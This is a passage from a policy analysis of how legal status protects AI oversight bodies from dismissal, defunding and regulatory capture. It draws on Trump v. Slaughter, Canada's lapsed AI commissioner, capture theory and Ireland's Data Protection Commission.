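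Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision, arguing in part that a court not created by an act of Congress could not be independent. The General Court rejected the challenge on 3 September 2025. It gave more weight to the safeguards for the judges' independence than to the legal instrument that created their court. The attorney general can dismiss the judges only for cause, and neither the attorney general nor the intelligence agencies may interfere with their work.

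The General Court assessed the decision on the facts of July 2023, when the privacy board still had a quorum, so the dismissals of 2025 could not affect the result. An EU country that dismissed members of its own data protection authority in this way would have breached EU law under the Hungarian ruling. The General Court stressed that the Commission must keep monitoring American law and can suspend or repeal its decision if protection declines. Latombe appealed in October 2025.

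The judgment helps AI bodies based on a decree, because it accepts that rules made by the executive can secure independence. But it assessed the review court's independence at only one moment. A president could revoke the executive order at any time, which would end the guarantees it contains.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves open

Unlike the privacy board's statute, the Federal Trade Commission's had a removal clause, but it did not protect the commissioners either. The clause allowed a president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these, on the grounds that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

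In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president and be removable by the president. The 1935 precedent rested on the view that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, which the majority found unconvincing for a body that enforces some 80 statutes. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution never mentions the president removing executive officials, and that Congress has been creating independent commissions since 1887.

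The consequences soon reached other agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of at least eight agencies had challenged their removal in court. One was Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board, whose dismissal the D.C. Circuit had allowed. Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear her case in October 2026. Congress could respond by taking powers back from these agencies, but Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto such a bill.

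The Federal Reserve remains an exception, although the ruling on it was narrow. In *Trump v. Cook*, a 5–4 majority kept in place an order protecting governor Lisa Cook while the litigation continues. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, explains that the administration had not let Cook answer the accusations against her. According to Ballotpedia, whether Trump can remove Cook for cause will depend partly on the facts.

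The most useful passage for a future AI agency is in the official summary of the *Slaughter* judgment, which says that "Not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power" and cites *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). In the cited passage, the Court let a commission partly appointed by Congress investigate and report, because congressional committees can do the same, but did not let it enforce the law.

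This supports removal protection for an AI body that only tests models, investigates incidents and publishes its findings. The case for protection is less clear if the body can also demand documents, because it may depend on whether the body uses that power to inform Congress or to build cases against companies. Separating the tester from the regulator would mainly help developers speak openly in Britain, but in the United States it could also protect testers from removal by the president.

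Congress could instead place a testing body in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The head of that office serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. A testing body there could not enforce anything and would depend on Congress for all its money.

The privacy board could become the first test of how far these exceptions go, since it advises and reports but regulates nobody. But the D.C. Circuit may never reach that question. In its 2025 order, the court asked whether Congress had restricted the president's power at all, and if the answer is no, it doesn't need to consider the Constitution. An AI statute should therefore state the protection explicitly rather than leave judges to infer it.

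### Bodies that ended early or never began

The British government opened the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 to advise it on data and AI, and said it intended to put the centre on a statutory footing, but never did. The centre's advisory board disbanded in September 2023, the same year as the AI Council. In February 2024 the remaining staff became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the science ministry. Ministers needed nobody's permission to end the centre's outside board and separate identity, though much of the staff's work on AI assurance continued.

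A statute would probably have slowed this down. But waiting for one also has risks, as Canada's proposed AI and Data Commissioner shows. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, provided for the post. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends a session and all unfinished government bills with it, so the post was never created. Two months earlier, a Canadian minister had launched the country's AI safety institute without an act, and the institute survived the prorogation.

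Studies such as Lewis's compare the survival of statutory agencies and others from the day they open, so they cannot capture the risk that a bill fails and the agency never opens. A government that wants oversight soon may do better to open a body by ministerial decision and seek the statute afterwards, as long as it does then seek it.

Even if it had passed, the Canadian bill would also have given the commissioner little security. Under the bill, the industry minister "may" designate a senior official of the ministry as commissioner, to help the minister administer and enforce the act. The minister could therefore have left the post empty or given it to someone else.

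### Closure, dismissal and lack of money

A statute that requires a body to exist is the best protection against closure, especially where the body's opponents do not control the legislature, but it does not keep members in office. That takes express limits on the grounds for dismissal, terms that end in different years, and a right for members to stay until their successors arrive. A low quorum, or a rule that lets the remaining members and staff publish reports, would also make dismissals less damaging. American regulators can still have all of these protections except effective limits on the grounds for dismissal.

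Funding is the hardest thing for a statute to protect, because a hostile legislature that cannot agree on repeal can still stop funding the body. The US Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology from 1972 until 1995, when Congress cut off its funding and it closed. The act that created it is still in force, but its main remaining benefit is that, as supporters have argued, Congress could reopen the office simply by funding it.

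Funding from outside the yearly budget protects an agency only if its leaders collect the money. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded by the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau may draw by almost half. An AI body funded by its own fees would face the same danger if a president could install a director who declined to charge them. A statute could reduce this danger by setting the fees and making companies pay them automatically.

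## Can legal status protect an AI body from capture?

A fixed term and a secure budget protect an AI body mainly from politicians, but companies have other ways to influence it. Regulatory capture occurs when such influence consistently shifts a public body's decisions away from the public interest and towards the interests of those it oversees. Accusations of capture are common in AI policy, but showing that a decision pleased a company is not enough to prove it.

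### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its best-known form in a 1971 article. He argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Established airlines, for example, benefit when a licensing board keeps new airlines out. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although it has become almost synonymous with the idea. An essay in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in the article, starting with the claim that industries acquire their regulation "as a rule".

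Stigler also thought that researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that nearly every rule benefits someone, so anyone looking for winners will nearly always find some. Under their stricter test, anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest in a way that others could challenge, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry deliberately sought this shift and plausibly caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are far more common.

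Capture also varies in degree. Suppose an AI regulator's rules prevent €100 million of harm a year and cost €40 million. If companies get the rules weakened and the harm prevented falls to €70 million, the public still gains €30 million a year, and Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak. If it falls to €30 million, the public loses €10 million a year and the capture is strong. More generally, capture is strong when the rules' remaining net benefit is below the minimum that justifies having them, which is zero in this example.

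Only strong capture is a reason to abolish a regulator or replace it completely. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They think companies now more often try to weaken rules ("corrosive" capture) than to build barriers against competitors. The book also covers cultural capture, in which officials adopt the industry's outlook and believe they are serving the public. Cultural capture is hard to fit into a test that requires intent, because it may happen without anyone setting out to persuade the officials.

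Defining the public interest is the hardest part of the test. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking for it in the statutes a legislature has passed, so that capture means departing from what the legislature intended. On this view, a statute makes capture easier to detect. If an act tells an institute to test models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, outsiders can compare its conduct with those tasks. It is harder to accuse CAISI, the American centre, of departing from its mission, because the commerce secretary wrote that mission and can rewrite it.

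### Pressure from companies and from politicians

People often blame an industry for what politicians have done. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, became a standard example of a captured regulator. Christopher Carrigan found, in a study that Moss and Carpenter summarise, that the pressure to favour the industry also came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency conflicting aims. Another study in their book found that political appointees affected the enforcement of mine safety rules beyond the industry's influence.

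The administration paused CAISI's publications and removed Collin Burns. Some developers may have welcomed the pause, but there is no public evidence that any asked for it, so neither event meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

Political pressure and industry capture call for different laws. Protecting the director from removal and banning ministers from instructing the body help it resist ministers, including those acting for a company that has lobbied them. These protections do nothing about a director who already shares the company's views. They can even prolong industry capture, because they make such a director harder to replace.

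### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts from January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British organisations. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy, set out in a table, and asked which mattered most in AI. The table in this section lists the most common answers.

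| Channel | Interviews | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials towards certain risks and solutions |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding research, lending computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts, publicising favourable cases |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to engineers and chief executives |
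| Influence through the media | 7 | Sponsored articles, joint events |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Those who worried about it mostly expected weak rules or none, which is called corrosive capture. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one thought legal barriers to entry hardly mattered in an industry with "billion-dollar training runs". Nobody suggested that companies were trying to capture policy through the design of oversight bodies.

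That last finding may be out of date, because at the time of the interviews the American institute was only a few months old and there were few AI rules to enforce. The sample was small, and it was not random because Wei and colleagues found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and referrals. The interviewees were also shown a table of channels, which may have prompted some of their answers. Above all, the interviews record what informed people believed about influence in the United States, and cannot show whether that influence changed any decision.

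Later studies provide stronger evidence for the finding on agenda-setting than for capture. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined the AI hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The industry therefore had the best opportunity to tell senators what AI was and which rules were realistic.

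*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and counts 249 instances in 100 news articles. The counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles sampled from the months around three AI summits. Two people coded each article. At first they agreed fully on only 21 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35, and they settled the differences by discussion.

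One of the most frequent categories was breaking existing laws or interpreting them in a self-serving way, which may be serious but doesn't require influence over a regulator. Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they say their study cannot measure how much of it occurs or what causes it. Their list is therefore most useful as a guide to where to look for capture.

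### Access and information

Developers know far more about their models than any public body does. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes fast, the industry knows more than the regulator, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave examples of companies withholding information, such as OpenAI publishing little about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models.

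Compulsory access is the most direct legal remedy. A duty to publish results would also help, since an institute could not then quietly drop embarrassing ones. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argued that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". But without compulsory access, the British institute would have to give up most of its pre-release testing to meet that standard.

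An institute with full access still has to understand what it receives. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose model Moss and Carpenter describe, argues that in very complex fields an honest regulator may appear to favour industry because it needs the industry's knowledge. Some economists recommend dividing oversight between several bodies as a defence against capture, but this could make the problem worse by spreading the experts more thinly.

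### Jobs in government and industry

Regulators struggle to recruit AI specialists because companies pay more, as von Knebel notes in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila. Borrowing staff from companies builds expertise but raises concerns about the revolving door between government and industry.

Hiring people from government can bring a company contacts and access. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. In France, Cédric O, a former digital minister, became an adviser to the AI developer Mistral, held shares in it, and lobbied for looser rules in the EU AI Act. The interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in 2024, but several expected it to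 matter more once there were rules to enforce.

A cooling-off rule makes officials wait before they take certain jobs or lobby their former colleagues. American criminal law bars former senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but they can join a company immediately and advise it behind the scenes. The rule also doesn't stop an evaluator from going easy on a future employer. The British institute's fixed-term appointments add to this risk, because its experts know roughly when they will need their next job.

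A longer ban would protect decisions better, but many good candidates would not accept it. Perhaps the best compromise is to ban evaluators from joining a company whose models they have recently tested, and pay them during the waiting period. Staff should also disclose shares in developers, which can be worth far more than a government salary. However, one interviewee told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices often don't know enough about the AI industry to spot a conflict.

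### Writing the tests

A company can influence oversight without hiding anything if it helps decide what the tests measure. An institute that tests only for help with biological weapons will not find out whether the police misuse the same model. One researcher told Wei and colleagues that military and surveillance uses had gone unnoticed because of the attention given to text and image generation. Others worried that companies' own safety policies were setting the agenda for later regulation.

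Companies also have an advantage when a debate becomes very technical. A former congressional staffer compared such debates to arguing with the military about its own statistics, since the military knows and produces more of them.

The law could require an institute to publish its draft methods, invite comments, name the companies that contributed and give reasons for its choices. This would let academics and rival companies object to a test that is too easy. Moss and Carpenter cite a study of the US Department of Transportation in which comments from state and local officials counterbalanced the influence of business. An AI institute could similarly seek comments from hospitals, police forces or schools that have to deal with the consequences of AI.

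An open consultation favours organisations that can pay people to write long answers. Publishing a complete test lets developers train their models to pass it, and some biological tests would be dangerous to publish. An institute therefore has to keep part of its work secret, and outsiders cannot check that part for industry influence. Experts with security clearance and no ties to developers could review it, if the institute can find any.

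### Competition for investment

Governments want AI companies to build data centres and create jobs, so a company can gain influence just by choosing where to invest. In Birhane and colleagues' articles, governments that adopted the industry's framing of an issue most often appealed to competitiveness.

Independent funding and a ban on instructions make it harder for an investment minister to have a case dropped. These protections work only while the legislature supports them, and its members also want jobs in their constituencies. A body that faithfully applies lenient rules is not captured if parliament chose those rules openly after a fair debate. But if companies obtained the rules by misleading parliament, the capture happened in the legislature, and the regulator's independence cannot undo it.

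### Ireland's Data Protection Commission

Ireland shows how these pressures can affect a regulator with strong legal protection. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters there, and under the GDPR the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads cross-border investigations. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) therefore supervises Meta, Google and TikTok, among others, on behalf of people across the EU. It is also the lead authority for OpenAI, whose European subsidiary is in Dublin.

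The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, has for years accused the DPC of leniency. According to ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023), the DPC had finalised only eight decisions in big investigations since 2018, and its budget had grown to the fifth largest among Europe's data protection authorities, so lack of money was not the main problem. Silicon Republic's *GDPR measures are ‘failing’ to reign in Big Tech, report claims* (2023) reports ICCL's finding that the DPC had resolved 83% of its cross-border complaints amicably. A settlement may suit the complainant, but it leaves no ruling that would make the company treat everyone else the same way.

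The strongest evidence comes from other regulators. The DPC has to send its draft decisions to its European counterparts, and if it rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board decides by vote. ICCL calculated that the board had overruled 67% of the DPC's decisions in EU investigations in favour of tougher sanctions, although the number of decisions was small. In December 2020 the DPC proposed to fine WhatsApp at most €50 million, and after the board's decision in 2021 the final fine was €225 million. In July 2022 the DPC proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States, and the board's ruling in 2023 led to a fine of €1.2 billion.

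The DPC's defenders can point to its more recent record. In 2024 it fined LinkedIn €310 million and Meta €251 million, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024*. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million for sending Europeans' data to China. It also opened an inquiry that year into X's use of personal data to train generative AI, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* (2026) shows that the DPC imposed nearly half of all European data protection fines in 2025.

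The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that companies have paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines imposed by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), or less than half a percent. Irish courts must confirm a fine before the DPC can collect it. Bracy's *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 large inquiries the DPC has completed are in litigation.

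The prospect of defending every step in court may partly explain the caution of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, since it leads a regulator to work slowly and avoid uncertain arguments. Moss and Carpenter include judicial review among the safeguards against capture, because judges can strike down decisions that favour an industry without good reason. But in Ireland, companies with large legal budgets have used the courts mainly to delay penalties.

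### A former lobbyist as regulator

In September 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney as the DPC's third commissioner, for five years. Sweeney had worked at Meta from 2015 to 2021, including as head of public policy for WhatsApp in Europe, and then at the payments company Stripe. Another candidate complained because the interview panel included a lawyer who had previously worked for technology interests, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*.

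More than 40 civil society groups protested to the EU's justice commissioner about a former Meta lobbyist's appointment to the Irish data commission, PYMNTS (2025) reports. ICCL then filed a formal complaint with the European Commission, arguing that EU law requires regulators to be "above any suspicion of partiality" (The Record, *Former Meta lobbyist's appointment to Irish data commission 'conflict of interest'*). The Irish justice department said it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment. A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that the Commission was "not empowered to take action" on such appointments.

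The European Commission sued Germany, Austria and Hungary over the independence of their authorities, but those cases concerned government influence. Sweeney's appointment appears to pass all four tests they set: nobody instructs the commissioners, nobody supervises them, their staff answer to them, and they have fixed terms. The GDPR requires members to be qualified and to avoid incompatible work, but it sets no cooling-off period for people who come from industry.

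Sweeney told Bracy's organisation, a professional association for privacy specialists, that scrutiny was appropriate. She and the other two commissioners had agreed that she would stay out of decisions on Meta and Stripe and related matters from her years there. She also argued that industry experience complements her colleagues' skills and that regulators need more of it. Recusal can work with three commissioners, but it keeps one of them out of cases about one of the DPC's most important companies. It also doesn't cover general questions that another company's case might settle for Meta too, such as when a company may train AI on personal data.

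The government has since made a similar choice for Ireland's next online safety commissioner, who is to be Sinéad McSweeney, a former Twitter executive, according to The Irish Times' *Former Twitter executive to become State’s next online safety commissioner* (2026). Her past job does not prove that she is loyal to the industry, and she had taken Twitter to court before settling in 2022. But repeatedly appointing regulators from the industry may lead to cultural capture by narrowing the range of views among them.

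Criticism of the Irish government has also grown. Ryan (2026), a senior fellow at ICCL, wrote in November that UN experts were in contact with the government about its supervision of large technology companies. A critic in The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) complains of "too much overlap between Big Tech interests and the Irish government".

None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's full test. The GDPR defines the public interest, and the board's rulings suggest that the DPC's drafts fell short of it. But the evidence doesn't show that the companies' actions caused this, since caution about the courts or an honest disagreement over the law could also explain it. The claim that the DPC was too lenient is therefore much better supported than the claim that companies captured it.

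The most effective safeguard in the Irish case was the European Data Protection Board, because regulators from countries with less to lose could overrule Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The AI Act gives its AI Board no comparable vote over national authorities. A country that hopes to attract AI companies could enforce the act leniently, and other countries could do little beyond complaining to the European Commission.

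### Is industry support for codification a form of capture?

In October 2024, AI companies, universities and non-profits asked Congress to write the American AI safety institute into law. Paul Winfree, an official in President Trump's first administration, called this "classic regulatory capture" in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*. He argued that large companies were choosing their own regulator and could use it to stifle competition.

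Winfree also complained that the institute had no authorisation from Congress and too little accountability. A statute is the usual remedy for both, yet he urged Congress to reject one, arguing that lobbying would taint any institute it produced. But Congress could hold hearings, rewrite the tasks and refuse the money rather than accept the institute as the companies had described it.

The companies' letter shows deliberate action, one part of Carpenter and Moss's test, but not a shift away from the public interest. The theory of entry barriers fits the institute badly because it was not a regulator and could not keep a competitor off the market. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), although sceptical of a central AI regulator, notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than seeking new barriers.

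Support for codification also extends well beyond the industry. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office, lists endorsements of the Senate bill that would authorise CAISI, including those of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that belongs to NIST's AI consortium, and of the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaign for safeguards. The trade group complained that the British institute had ten times the staff and funding. This suggests that the industry does not want a weak tester, though it may well prefer a strong tester to a regulator.

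Corrosive capture is a more plausible danger, because companies could offer to cooperate with a voluntary centre in return for fewer binding rules. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government give companies relief from state AI laws if they worked with it voluntarily. The draft Great American AI Act would put the centre in statute and also limit state laws, and both House texts restrict governments from regulating companies with information those companies gave the centre. These limits and restrictions deserve more suspicion than codification itself, but a critic who calls them capture would have to show that developers' lobbying produced them and that the public would be worse off.

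A statute adds accountability only if it imposes the right duties. Congress could require CAISI to publish its agreements with developers, list the companies that helped design its tests and restrict where evaluators may work next. Leaving CAISI without a statute does not keep companies away from it, because they already negotiate their testing agreements with its staff, and no law requires CAISI to disclose what they asked for.
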